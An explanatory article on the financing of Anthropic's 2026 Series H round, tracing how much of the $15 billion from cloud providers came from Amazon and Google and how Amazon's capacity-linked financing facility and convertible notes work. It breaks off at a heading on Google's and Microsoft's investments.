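# The $15 Billion from Cloud Providers in Anthropic's Series H

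## What was Anthropic's Series H, and why do cloud providers invest in AI companies?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude family of models. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes it as a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires such a company to balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Anthropic was private until November 2026 and raised most of its money in funding rounds, which start-ups usually letter in order (Series A, Series B and so on). The largest round, Series H, came on May 28, 2026.

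Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion in its Series H at a valuation of $965 billion. Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the round, and Capital Group, Coatue, D1 Capital Partners, GIC, ICONIQ and XN co-led it. Many other asset managers and funds invested, including Blackstone, Fidelity and Temasek, as did the memory chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix. Anthropic said the total includes "$15 billion of previously committed investments from hyperscalers", of which $5 billion came from Amazon.

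A hyperscaler, or cloud provider, is a company that rents out computing power on a very large scale. Three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, have invested in Anthropic and also sell it the computing power it uses to train and run Claude. Hyperscalers had promised $15 billion of the Series H, a little under a quarter of the total, before the round took place. Other investors put in the remaining $50 billion.

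Few companies reach a Series H. *What's rarer than a unicorn?* (Roytburg, 2026) lists Facebook, Lyft, Discord and Slack among those that have, and notes that the round valued Anthropic above OpenAI. Two weeks before Anthropic's round, the defence company Anduril raised $5 billion in its own Series H, a record for its industry and the same amount that Amazon put into Anthropic's.

### How a funding round sets a price

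In a priced round, a company and its new investors agree on what the company is worth before their money arrives. This is the pre-money valuation. Dividing it by the number of existing shares gives a price per share, and the company issues new shares at that price. Adding the new money gives the post-money valuation. For Series H the sum is simple:

$965 billion (post-money) − $65 billion (new money) = $900 billion (pre-money)

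If everyone paid the same price, the new shares came to 65/965 of the company, or about 6.7%, and the earlier owners' combined share fell to about 93.3%. The cloud providers may have paid a different price, because they made their commitments before the Series H price was set. Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a listing on a marketplace for private companies' shares, reports that "Series H-1" raised $41.29 billion at $589.01 a share. This is well short of $65 billion, which suggests that the round had more than one part.

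A share price also means little without a share count. At $589.01 a share, Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May implies about 1.64 billion shares. In November, the company sold stock to the public at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*, cites a Financial Times figure of about $1.49 trillion for the whole company on a fully diluted basis, which includes shares that options and similar rights could still create. That implies about 18 billion shares. The share price was lower because there were far more shares, even though the company was worth over 50% more than in May.

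In the previous round, the Series G in February 2026, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a post-money valuation of $380 billion, so the pre-money valuation was $350 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Amazon and Google each agreed in April to invest more at the same $350 billion figure, which Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) identifies as the February valuation without the money raised in that round. By then other investors were offering to buy in at more than $800 billion, and Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) describes the gap as a sign that Amazon had negotiated better terms than other recent investors. A billion dollars bought about 0.26% of the company at February's post-money valuation and about 0.10% at May's, so the date of a commitment can affect an investor's stake as much as the amount invested.

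Investors in private rounds usually receive preferred stock. Its holders are paid before common stockholders if the company is sold or wound up, but it can come without ordinary voting rights. A convertible note is a loan designed to turn into shares at a later date on agreed terms. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had marked up the value of its Anthropic holdings because of Series G and because some of its convertible notes had turned into preferred stock.

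### Why an AI company needs both cash and reserved capacity

In the AI industry, "compute" means the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI models. Companies measure large data centres by the power they draw, in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Anthropic mainly uses three families of chip, Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Amazon's Trainium and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

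Anthropic depends almost entirely on all this. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the S-1 on the company's need for "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", in a market where it bids against some of the richest technology companies in the world. A developer that runs short of compute must either ration existing customers' usage or train its next model more slowly than its rivals train theirs.

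Anthropic's run-rate revenue (the current pace of sales, projected over a year) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April 2026 and more than $47 billion in May. In its April announcement of more computing capacity from Amazon, Anthropic said that growth in consumer use had hurt reliability and performance at peak hours, for paying subscribers as well as free users. The new capacity would take time to arrive, even though both companies wanted it quickly. The agreement covers up to 5 gigawatts, of which Anthropic expected nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of the year.

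AI companies sign long contracts because a data centre needs land, a power connection, buildings and chips before it can operate, and a company that waits for demand to appear will find that somebody else has taken the capacity. Forlini reports that some of Anthropic's agreements start only between 2028 and 2031, and that the longest of those starting in 2026 and 2027 run for 20 years. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) calls compute capacity "the currency of the AI race", which is a fair description, though buyers have to order capacity years in advance.

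Anthropic's need for outside cash is less clear than its spending on training suggests. The usual explanation is that a developer pays for training long before the resulting model earns anything, and Anthropic's accounts support this. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models in the first half of 2026, about four times the $2.4 billion it cost to serve customers. But revenue in the same six months was $16.28 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) calculated from the filing that the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and had taken in more cash than it spent over the half-year.

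So by October Anthropic had hardly spent any of the money. So far, the money has mainly served to back the company's commitments. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic's compute commitments are several times its cash. Kahn points out that it owes much of this whether or not it uses the capacity, while many of its own customers can cut their usage or leave at little notice. A supplier deciding whether to build capacity for Anthropic therefore has good reason to check how much cash it has. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) found from contracts attached to the S-1 that some suppliers of computing power also lend Anthropic money and buy its shares, on terms that depend on how many chips arrive and how much revenue it earns.

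### What a cloud provider gains

The most direct gain is a very large customer. When Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest $5 billion, and up to $20 billion more later, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Microsoft's deal of November 2025 was similar but smaller. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft committed to invest up to $5 billion (Anthropic, 2025). In both cases the promised spending is at least four times the provider's maximum new investment. This spending is revenue, not profit, because the provider has to use it to build and power the data centres.

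Amazon and Google also get a heavy user for the chips they design. A new AI chip is hard to sell until someone has trained a leading model on it, and Anthropic does this publicly. It was using more than a million Trainium2 chips by April 2026. Amazon says that engineers at Annapurna Labs, its chip-design unit, talk with Anthropic's engineers almost daily, and that what they learn from training Claude shapes the next generation of Trainium. Amazon sells these chips, so its press-release claims, including those about low cost, are weaker evidence than the number of chips Anthropic uses. For Google, the equivalent is an agreement, mentioned in Anthropic's Series H announcement, for 5 GW of next-generation TPU capacity from Google and the chipmaker Broadcom.

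The providers also resell Claude. More than 100,000 customers run it on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that gives businesses access to AI models. A business that already keeps its data with AWS can add Claude without opening an account elsewhere. Google offers Claude on Vertex AI, and Microsoft offers it on Foundry and has built it into its Copilot assistants. Reselling Claude was particularly important to Amazon at the start. Fortune's *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in ChatGPT rival Anthropic* (2023) presented the first deal as an attempt to catch up in generative AI.

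Finally, cloud providers gain a stake that can rise in value. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic before April 2026 and added $5 billion that month. In June, before the S-1 gave exact holdings, Fortune used Amazon's public filings to estimate that its stake was worth between $135 billion and $160 billion. Even the low end is about ten times what Amazon had invested.

A provider may not need to own shares to win the business. SpaceX agreed to rent GPU capacity to Anthropic in the same weeks as the Amazon and Google deals, and it is not among the investors that Anthropic named in Series H. Providers therefore seem to add an equity stake to a supply contract because they expect the shares to rise, or because the cash helps their customer grow and buy more. They may also invest defensively. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI products that compete with Claude, and a stake in a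 rival lets an investor recover part of any business it loses to that rival. None of the three has given this as its reason, though, and the S-1 focuses instead on the risk to Anthropic that suppliers who are also competitors may serve their own compute needs first.

### From the first Amazon deal to the stock market

Google invested in Anthropic before Amazon did, putting in almost $400 million, according to a February 2023 Bloomberg report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in AI startup Anthropic* (2023). But Amazon's deal in September 2023 set the pattern. Anthropic's *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon* announced the investment together with the choice of AWS as Anthropic's primary cloud provider, the use of Trainium and the sale of Claude through Bedrock.

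Later deals were much larger and came much closer together. Sophia and Kachwala (2026) reported in *Google to invest up to $40 billion in AI rival Anthropic* that Google's deal followed Amazon's by only a few days. Four days after Series H, Anthropic sent US regulators a confidential draft of its S-1 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 25, 2023 | Amazon agrees to invest up to $4 billion |
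| November 18, 2025 | Microsoft agrees to invest up to $5 billion, and Nvidia up to $10 billion |
| February 12, 2026 | Series G: $30 billion at $380 billion post-money |
| April 20, 2026 | Amazon invests $5 billion and may add up to $20 billion |
| April 24, 2026 | Google commits $10 billion and may add up to $30 billion |
| May 28, 2026 | Series H: $65 billion at $965 billion post-money |
| June 1, 2026 | Anthropic submits a confidential draft S-1 |
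| October 26, 2026 | Anthropic files its S-1 publicly |
| November 19, 2026 | Shares begin trading on the Nasdaq exchange after a public offering at $83 each |

Adding up the amounts in the table would overstate what Anthropic received, because several are maximums and some of the money appears twice. Series G included part of what Microsoft and Nvidia had pledged three months earlier, and Series H likewise included $15 billion that cloud providers had already committed. Such commitments are reported when providers make them and again when a funding round includes them, by which time the company's valuation may have more than doubled.

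## Where did the $15 billion come from?

Of the $15 billion that cloud providers put into Series H, Anthropic attributed $5 billion to Amazon and did not say who supplied the other $10 billion. Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are publicly traded, so they must file quarterly financial reports called 10-Qs. Their reports for April to June 2026 cover the period of Series H, and Anthropic's S-1 describes the same agreements. Together, these filings indicate that Amazon put in $5 billion on top of what it had invested in April, and that Google very probably supplied all of the remaining $10 billion.

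### Amazon bought twice

Writing on the day of the round, Roytburg assumed Amazon's part of Series H was the $5 billion it had announced in April. This was a reasonable guess, since the buyer and the amount were the same and Anthropic described the money as previously committed.

Amazon's second-quarter accounts contradict the guess that Anthropic simply counted the April investment as part of Series H. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) lists two purchases from Amazon's 10-Q for the quarter, $5 billion each of Series G and Series H non-voting preferred stock. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* gives the same $10 billion total. If the guess were right, Amazon would have reported buying only $5 billion of stock.

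The amount Amazon still had to invest also suggests that its Series H money was separate from the money it invested in April. Amazon promised in April to invest up to $20 billion more through a financing facility, from which Anthropic may request money once it meets certain conditions. EconoTimes, citing the 10-Q, reports that the Series H purchase left $15 billion of this available. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, found the same $15 billion in Anthropic's S-1, which records the stock Amazon bought under the April agreement as about $5.0 billion of "Series G-2". If the April money and the Series H money were the same, the full $20 billion would still have been available.

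Amazon could buy Series G stock two months after Anthropic announced that round because Anthropic issued additional non-voting shares, called Series G-2. Amazon and Google both bought these shares at February's valuation.

By June 30, Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic: $8 billion in convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, $5 billion in Series G-2 and $5 billion in Series H. The total as of April was $13 billion, which is also the figure reached by mistakenly counting the two 2026 purchases as one.

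Amazon probably made its Series H investment in May by exercising an option. Its first-quarter 10-Q disclosed an option to invest up to $5.0 billion in Anthropic's future equity financings, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. The only evidence that Amazon used this option is that it invested exactly $5 billion in Series H. The $5 billion was then deducted from the facility under the agreement, according to EconoTimes, which cites Amazon's own filing.

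### The other $10 billion

The only obvious sources for the other $10 billion are Google and Microsoft, which had both promised Anthropic money before May. Microsoft had pledged up to $5 billion, some of which may already have gone into Series G. So unless Microsoft had made a further commitment, it could have covered at most half of the $10 billion, and Google must have covered the rest.

Google's figures account for all of the $15 billion. The table starts with the maximum that Amazon and Google each agreed in April to invest, then subtracts what each spent on Series G-2 stock and what each could still invest as of June 30.

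| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum investment announced in April 2026 | $25 billion | $40 billion |
| Less Series G-2 stock bought | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Less financing still available on June 30 | $15 billion | $20 billion |
| Amount left to explain | $5 billion | $10 billion |

For Amazon, the remainder equals the Series H purchase reported in its 10-Q, which is a good reason to trust the same subtraction for Google. The two remainders also add up to $15 billion, the total Anthropic announced.

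The $40 billion figure for Google comes from press reports, but the contracts lead to a similar result without it. Rijo found that Google's agreement with Anthropic, an exhibit to the S-1, covered $30 billion of funding tied to revenue targets. Zinner reports from the S-1 that $20 billion was available on June 30 and that Anthropic had drawn none of it. The facility had therefore shrunk by $10 billion without any draws.

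A direct purchase of shares in Series H would explain the missing $10 billion, because the agreement treats at least one other share purchase in the same way. Google also had an option to buy up to $10 billion of stock alongside Anthropic's public offering, and any such purchase would reduce the financing available. That option cannot account for the missing amount, because the offering was still almost five months away at the end of June.

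Cape Fear Advisors point out that Amazon names Anthropic in its filings and gives exact figures for its stake, while Google reports a commitment without naming the other party. In its second-quarter 10-Q, Alphabet (2026) describes $20.0 billion of possible future funding for "a private company", which is almost certainly Anthropic. The funding depends on operational and financial milestones through 2030. These terms closely match Anthropic's description of its agreement with Google, which allows up to $20 billion through December 2030, subject to revenue targets and to conditions in certain computing capacity agreements. Alphabet reported no commitment of this type at the end of 2025.

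The strongest evidence that Alphabet bought Series H shares is how much cash it spent on non-marketable securities, which are mainly stakes in private companies. In its first-quarter 10-Q, Alphabet (2026) reported buying $906 million of them. The total for the first half of the year was $22.05 billion, so Alphabet spent about $21.1 billion in the second quarter. Two purchases of $10 billion, one in Series G-2 and one in Series H, would leave about $1.1 billion for other purchases. That is an ordinary amount for Alphabet, which spent about $1.35 billion in the second quarter of 2025.

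Other explanations fit less well. If Google had bought only the Series G-2 stock, Alphabet would have had to put more than $11 billion into other private investments within three months. If Google and Microsoft had each supplied $5 billion of the Series H money, Alphabet would still have made about $6 billion of other purchases, several times its usual amount. Google's $5 billion would also explain only half of the $10 billion fall in its facility.

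The original cost of the stakes that Alphabet records under its main accounting method for private holdings rose by a net $18.2 billion in the quarter, less than the $20 billion that two $10 billion purchases should have added. After SpaceX went public in June, Alphabet moved its SpaceX shares to marketable securities, which removed their original cost from the total. Sales of other stakes would also have lowered it. Alphabet does not break the change down, so the match is approximate.

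The evidence that Google bought Series H stock is less direct than Amazon's entry for it. Alphabet's spending figure combines all of its private investments, so another large purchase could in principle produce the same total. It is much more likely that Google bought the stock, because another purchase would have to be about the right size, fall in the right quarter, and coincide with an unexplained $10 billion fall in Google's commitment to Anthropic.

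### Old promises and new cash

The $15 billion that Anthropic called "previously committed" was new cash from investors who had already promised it, not money Anthropic had before the round and was counting again. Amazon's commitment dated from April and Google's from an agreement signed in March, but Amazon reported buying its Series H stock between April and June, and Alphabet's accounts show a jump in spending on private companies in the same three months. Both companies paid for their Series G-2 stock separately.

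The round's total can therefore be correctly given as either $65 billion, counting all the cash Anthropic raised, or $50 billion, counting only money that had not been promised before the round. All of that $50 billion came from investors other than the cloud providers.

These figures also give the size of the overlap between the announcements. In April, Amazon and Google between them agreed to invest up to $65 billion, which happens to be the size of Series H. Adding the two figures gives $130 billion, but $15 billion of that appears twice. If Google was the other cloud provider, the correct total is $115 billion:

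$15 billion (Series G-2) + $65 billion (Series H) + $35 billion (still available on June 30) = $115 billion

Amazon and Google had "committed" this money, but in May they did not owe it to Anthropic unconditionally. Google's funding beyond its first $10 billion depended on revenue targets and other conditions, and Amazon's beyond its first $5 billion depended on milestones for computing capacity. An option is a weaker commitment, because its holder can choose not to use it. If Amazon used its option, Anthropic had to accept the $5 billion, but Amazon did not have to offer it in that form.

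This makes the Series H money more useful to Anthropic than one might infer from the word "previously". The company exchanged $15 billion that it might have received later, if it met the conditions, for $15 billion in May. It does not seem to have waited to meet the targets for Google's money, since it had drawn nothing from the Google facility by the end of June. The exchange reduced the amount Anthropic could still request from the two companies from up to $50 billion to up to $35 billion.

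### What price did the cloud providers pay?

An investment of $5 billion buys 1.32% of Anthropic at February's post-money valuation but 0.52% at the Series H valuation, so the size of the cloud providers' stakes depends on which valuation they invested at.

Amazon and Google paid the old price for the Series G-2 stock and most likely the new one for the Series H stock, though the evidence for the latter is indirect. Anthropic gave no share price in its announcement, and Rijo notes that the company blacked out several conversion prices in the financing agreements it published.

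The simplest evidence of the price is the name of the stock. Amazon recorded the April shares as Series G and the later ones as Series H, and companies normally sell all the shares in a series at the same price. There can be exceptions, because a series can have several parts with different prices. Forge's listing for "Series H-1" stock covers all but $23.7 billion of the round, so the cloud providers' $15 billion could be in another part. But that part could still have the same price, since Amazon's shares carry no ordinary votes, and this alone would be a reason for Anthropic to label them separately.

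Alphabet's accounts provide better evidence. On June 30 they listed its agreement to provide up to $20 billion more as a liability with an estimated value of $457 million. A small liability makes sense if Google has to provide the money on terms close to the market price, or slightly worse. If the agreement had let Google buy shares at February's price, it would have been an asset worth up to $25 billion to Alphabet, because the share price had risen to roughly 2.3 times that level by the end of May and $20 billion would have bought stock worth about $45 billion. The chance that Anthropic would miss its targets would reduce the asset's value, but probably not by much, because Anthropic says it has historically exceeded them.

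If the Series H money came out of the same commitment, Google probably had no right to buy those shares at February's price either. Similarly, EconoTimes reports that if Google used its option to buy shares at the time of the public offering, it would pay the same price as the public.

The investors' reported gains do not show where the $15 billion came from. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes Amazon's 10-Q as recording upward adjustments of about $50.5 billion on its Anthropic preferred stock in the second quarter, to reflect price changes in Anthropic's funding rounds. The adjustments show that Amazon used the new price to revalue shares it held, but not how much it paid for the latest ones. Alphabet reported a gain of $99 billion on its equity investments in the same quarter. Fortune (2026) attributes most of that gain to Anthropic and SpaceX but says each company's share is unclear.

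A discount would have been expensive for Anthropic's other shareholders. The $15 billion bought about 1.6% of the company at the Series H price. At February's price, it would have bought about 3.5%, a stake worth more than $33 billion at the Series H price. The investors who put in the other $50 billion would have had a strong reason to object.

The cloud providers' bargain in 2026 was the stock they bought under the March and April agreements. Amazon and Google spent $15 billion on Series G-2 shares at February's price. Those shares were worth about $34 billion at the Series H price, leaving aside any other shares that Anthropic issued in between. Amazon's $5 billion from April had become about $11.4 billion within six weeks. Amazon most likely paid the full Series H price for the $5 billion of stock it bought in that round, so it had no immediate gain on those shares.

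## How does Amazon's financing agreement work?

Amazon and Anthropic announced their new agreement on April 20, 2026, disclosing the amounts but few of the terms. Amazon said it would invest $5 billion that day and up to $20 billion later, "tied to certain commercial milestones", on top of the $8 billion it had already invested. Anthropic's announcement gave the same figures but did not mention milestones. Neither company explained what the milestones were, which company had to reach them, or what Amazon would get for the extra money.

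Amazon's investment is linked to Anthropic's pledge to spend more than $100 billion on AWS. According to Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter, the capacity Amazon delivers under the AWS contract determines how much of the $20 billion Anthropic can draw. Amazon's announcement ten days earlier had described the pledge first, then introduced the investment with the word "Separately".

The first $5 billion was an ordinary purchase of Series G-2 stock. The other $20 billion is a financing facility with more complicated terms.

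### What releases the money

Anthropic could not draw any money from the facility on the day it signed. Money becomes available as Amazon reaches "certain delivery milestones of compute capacity", and Anthropic then chooses whether and when to draw it. Zinner found in Anthropic's S-1 that the money comes in increments of $5 billion, so the original $20 billion was four increments.

A milestone is therefore some amount of computing capacity that AWS has delivered to Anthropic. Amazon mentions no condition about Anthropic's revenue, whereas Google's money depends mainly on that revenue.

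Accounts differ on who has to reach the milestones. Zinner writes that Anthropic meets them, while Amazon wrote that "we reach" them. Amazon's version is safer to follow, because Amazon signed the contract and AWS builds the data centres and installs the chips. Cape Fear Advisors read the 10-Q the same way in July. The difference matters if demand for Claude falls. If Anthropic had to use a certain amount of capacity to unlock the money, a slump could cut off the funding just when Anthropic needed cash. If Amazon only has to deliver the capacity, Anthropic can still draw the money during a slump, provided Amazon has delivered on time.

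Amazon therefore controls the event that obliges it to invest. It could in principle delay investing by delivering slowly, but that would also delay its AWS revenue, which is worth several times as much as the investment. The amended AWS contract includes obligations about the performance of Amazon's chips, so slow or faulty delivery could harm Amazon in other ways.

Anthropic attached its financing agreements to the S-1 as exhibits, but Rijo found that it had redacted the units of capacity that release Amazon's money, several conversion prices, and the price of each pod of chips. Three asterisks in brackets mark each redaction. US securities rules allow this for information that a company treats as confidential and not material, which roughly means not important enough to affect an investor's decision.

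Without that number, outsiders can't work out when each $5 billion becomes available. If the companies had spread the four increments evenly over the 5 gigawatts in the AWS agreement, each would require 1.25 gigawatts, and the nearly 1 gigawatt that Anthropic expected by the end of 2026 would be too little to release any of the money. If the first milestone were half a gigawatt, Anthropic might already be able to draw $5 billion. Anthropic expected significant Trainium2 capacity between April and June and large amounts of Trainium3 later in the year, so an early milestone is at least plausible.

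The $15 billion that was "available" under the facility on June 30 is the most that Anthropic can still receive if Amazon reaches every remaining milestone before the facility expires. Anthropic may not have been able to draw any of it in June.

### Amazon's option to invest early

Under the facility, Anthropic can require Amazon to invest once Amazon has delivered enough capacity, but Amazon cannot insist on investing. Amazon therefore also negotiated an option to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's later funding rounds. Each dollar Amazon invests through the option reduces the facility by a dollar.

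Amazon probably made its Series H purchase through this option, and the purchase cut the facility from four increments to three. Amazon's description of the option doesn't specify which increment was removed. If it was the last, Anthropic gave up money it might not have received for years, but if it was the first, Anthropic must now wait for a later milestone before it can draw any money.

The option was valuable to Amazon because Anthropic's share price was rising quickly. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives the Series H price as $58.90 a share, adjusted for a ten-for-one stock split in September. At that price, $5 billion buys about 85 million shares, compared with about 60 million at the $83 the public paid in November. Amazon would have lost this advantage if it had waited for Anthropic to draw the money after the listing, unless the hidden terms let it buy below the market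 price.

The option only changed when and how Amazon invested. It did not raise the total, as the full list of Amazon's investments and promises shows:

| Amazon's money | Amount | Position on June 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Convertible notes, 2023 to 2025 | $8 billion | Paid |
| Series G-2 preferred stock | $5 billion | Paid |
| Series H preferred stock | $5 billion | Paid |
| Remainder of the facility | $15 billion | Depends on delivery of capacity |
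| Total | $33 billion | |

The $33 billion total consists of the $18 billion that Amazon had already invested (8 + 5 + 5) and a further $15 billion. The April announcement divides the same total into $8 billion, $5 billion and $20 billion. The $20 billion includes the $5 billion option, so adding the option separately gives an incorrect total of $38 billion.

### Notes before the listing, shares after it

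Anthropic would have given Amazon new convertible notes for any draw made before a "liquidity event", which includes a public offering or a direct listing of Anthropic's shares. After such an event, Anthropic issues common stock to Amazon in exchange for cash.

The difference exists because a private company has no daily share price. A lender and a borrower can avoid arguing about the company's value by using a note and converting it into shares later. Once the shares trade on an exchange, anyone can look up the price.

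Anthropic appears to have drawn nothing before it listed in November. A draw would have added new notes to the ones Amazon already held, but Cape Fear Advisors report from the final prospectus that Amazon's notes still had a principal of $6.2 billion, the amount left from the older loans. Any future draws will therefore come under the rules for a public company.

Amazon will presumably receive Class N stock, a type of common stock that Anthropic created mainly for its business partners. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class N shares have the same economic rights as the Class A shares that the public bought, but no votes except where the law requires them. They generally convert into Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so Amazon could sell its shares to ordinary investors.

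The listing also set an end date for the facility, which expires 30 months after the liquidity event, in about May 2029. Amazon's contract to supply Anthropic runs until April 2036, so capacity that arrives in the last seven years will not release any money. If a milestone slips past the deadline, Anthropic loses the $5 billion tied to it.

Amazon struck a different deal with OpenAI the same year, buying $15 billion of its preferred stock and agreeing to buy another $35 billion. Subject to certain conditions, Amazon must buy whatever remains of the $35 billion when OpenAI meets specified milestones or goes public, whichever comes first. It can also invest any of the money sooner. Anthropic's public offering, by contrast, released none of the facility and started the countdown to its expiry.

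### The older notes and the 12% cap

Most of Amazon's claim on Anthropic comes from an earlier $8 billion, which it invested through interest-free convertible notes between the third quarter of 2023 and the fourth quarter of 2025. Some of the notes converted into non-voting preferred stock in early 2025 and early 2026. That left $6.2 billion in notes, so about $1.8 billion of the original principal had converted.

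The notes are attractive because they convert at prices from when Anthropic was a much smaller company. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gives two prices, about $2.09 and $5.05 a share, depending on whether the notes date from 2023 or 2024. Cape Fear Advisors found that the $6.2 billion converts into about 1.84 billion shares in total, an average of about $3.37 each. These figures make it possible to work out roughly how much of each kind was left:

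$2.2 billion ÷ $2.09 + $4.0 billion ÷ $5.05 ≈ 1.84 billion shares

The $4.0 billion is half of Amazon's original $8 billion, which suggests that all the higher-priced notes were still outstanding and that the $1.8 billion already converted came from the lower-priced ones.

The remaining notes did not convert because Amazon's agreement caps its share of Anthropic at 12%, and Zinner reports that converting them would have taken Amazon over that limit. Amazon has the right to waive the cap, but Cape Fear Advisors report that it has chosen not to. They also cite the prospectus's figure of 23.6% for the stake Amazon would hold without the cap.

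Amazon held about 1.94 billion shares after the public offering, or 14.6% of the 13.2 billion outstanding. That is above the 12% cap, but the cap probably uses a wider count that includes some shares Anthropic has not yet issued. Cape Fear Advisors reaches about 18.1 billion shares by adding employees' options and unvested stock, Amazon's remaining notes and several smaller items. Amazon's holding would be 12% of about 16.1 billion shares, which is between the two counts.

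At the offering, Anthropic converted enough of the notes to give Amazon about 293 million shares, which probably brought Amazon up to the cap. Notes for the other 1.55 billion shares became "rollover notes", which convert at the end of each quarter as far as the cap allows. They convert at the lowest of the existing price, the offering price and a ten-day average of the market price, so Amazon would get more shares for the same notes only if the stock fell below about $3.37.

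Amazon gains room under the cap when Anthropic issues shares to others, but only slowly. If Anthropic issues 100 million shares, Amazon can convert notes into another 12 to 14 million. At that rate, Anthropic would need to issue more than 11 billion new shares before Amazon could convert all of its notes. Amazon can gain room much faster by selling shares, because each share it sells to an outside buyer lets it convert notes into roughly one more. It could therefore sell shares for years while its reported stake hardly changed.

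### Repayment by set-off

Anthropic has to repay the principal of any notes that have not converted when they mature. It can pay in cash, but Zinner found that Amazon may instead choose a "set-off", which cancels debts that two parties owe each other, leaving only the difference.

Amazon can offset the loan only against money it owes Anthropic. It owes Anthropic money because it resells Claude to AWS customers and buys Claude for its own products. Anthropic's cloud computing bills don't help Amazon recover the loan, because they are also debts to Amazon.

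Suppose $5 billion of notes mature and Amazon owes Anthropic $2 billion under the commercial agreements that the set-off covers. Amazon keeps the $2 billion, and the loan falls to $3 billion. Anthropic has repaid part of its debt without sending any money, but it does not receive $2 billion that it would normally have used to pay staff and suppliers.

These amounts could be large. EconoTimes reports that cloud providers' marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion. Amazon could withhold only part of that, because the figure covers all the providers and the set-off applies only to certain agreements.

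Amazon currently has no reason to want its principal back. At November's offering price, the shares it could get for the rollover notes were worth more than twenty times the principal, so Amazon would surely waive the cap rather than accept repayment. The set-off protects Amazon if Anthropic's shares become almost worthless, because a lender that already holds a failing borrower's money is usually better off than one that has to seek payment alongside the other creditors.

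### Following one $5 billion draw

Suppose that in 2027 AWS finishes a group of data centres full of Trainium chips and hands the capacity over to Anthropic. This takes the total past one of the milestones, and $5 billion of the facility becomes available, though no money has moved yet. Anthropic can draw at once, wait for a better share price, or let the facility expire unused.

If Anthropic decides to draw while Amazon is well below the cap, Amazon pays $5 billion in cash for new shares, and Anthropic never has to repay the money. Other shareholders then own slightly less of a company with $5 billion more in cash. At $83 a share, Amazon would get about 60 million shares, or roughly 0.45% of the company. The actual price could be quite different, because the market will have moved and Anthropic has redacted some of the pricing terms.

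If Amazon is already at the cap, Anthropic still gets its $5 billion, but Amazon cannot take the shares. Zinner reports that any amount the cap prevents from becoming shares stays as interest-free notes, so Anthropic would owe Amazon $5 billion. The notes presumably convert later as room opens up under the cap. A draw can also produce both shares and notes. If Amazon had room for 20 million more shares at $83, it would receive those for about $1.7 billion and hold notes for the other $3.3 billion.

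The second case is closer to Amazon's position in late 2026, because Amazon still holds notes that the cap prevents it from converting. Unless Amazon waives the cap or sells some of its shares, a draw would mostly add to Anthropic's debt to Amazon. Borrowing on these terms is cheap because Amazon charges no interest, though it gets shares if the notes convert. By comparison, Broadcom charges Anthropic 9% interest a year on the notes that cover Anthropic's chip rent. At that rate, $5 billion would cost $450 million in the first year.

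Amazon funds draws in cash, and Amazon's description of the facility includes no limits on how Anthropic may spend the money. Anthropic could use the $5 billion to pay AWS, pay salaries, or rent computers from one of Amazon's competitors. Broadcom's notes, by contrast, can only take the place of rent.

### Money that becomes available when the bills rise

Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, points out that Anthropic owes its minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the providers deliver it. When AWS switches on a new block of chips, Anthropic's bills go up, and if the block completes a milestone, another $5 billion from Amazon becomes available in the same period.

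This timing lets Anthropic avoid selling shares years before it needs the money, and it lets Amazon avoid investing before it has built something that Anthropic will pay for. But each draw is a single payment, while Anthropic's bills continue for years. The remaining $15 billion is less than a seventh of the $110 billion or more that Anthropic has agreed to spend with Amazon, so most of the money for AWS must come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

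The facility also does little to help Anthropic if Amazon delivers capacity late. Anthropic's payments to AWS would rise more slowly, but it might have to rent replacement capacity elsewhere at short notice, and the late milestone would delay the money that could have paid for it. Anthropic had $131 billion in hand when it filed its S-1, so it could easily cope with such a delay in 2026. A delay would be more serious if Anthropic had already spent most of that money.

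Anthropic would probably need the facility most if Amazon delivered on time and demand for Claude then fell. It would owe minimum payments on capacity it could not fill, and new investors would be hard to find. On the published terms, Amazon would still have to supply any money that its deliveries had made available. But Anthropic would also reach the cap sooner if its share price were low, because a $5 billion draw equals about 60 million shares at $83 each and 250 million at $20. Anthropic would then probably receive more of the money as debt, when it would find debt hardest to repay.

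## How do Google's and Microsoft's investments differ from Amazon's?

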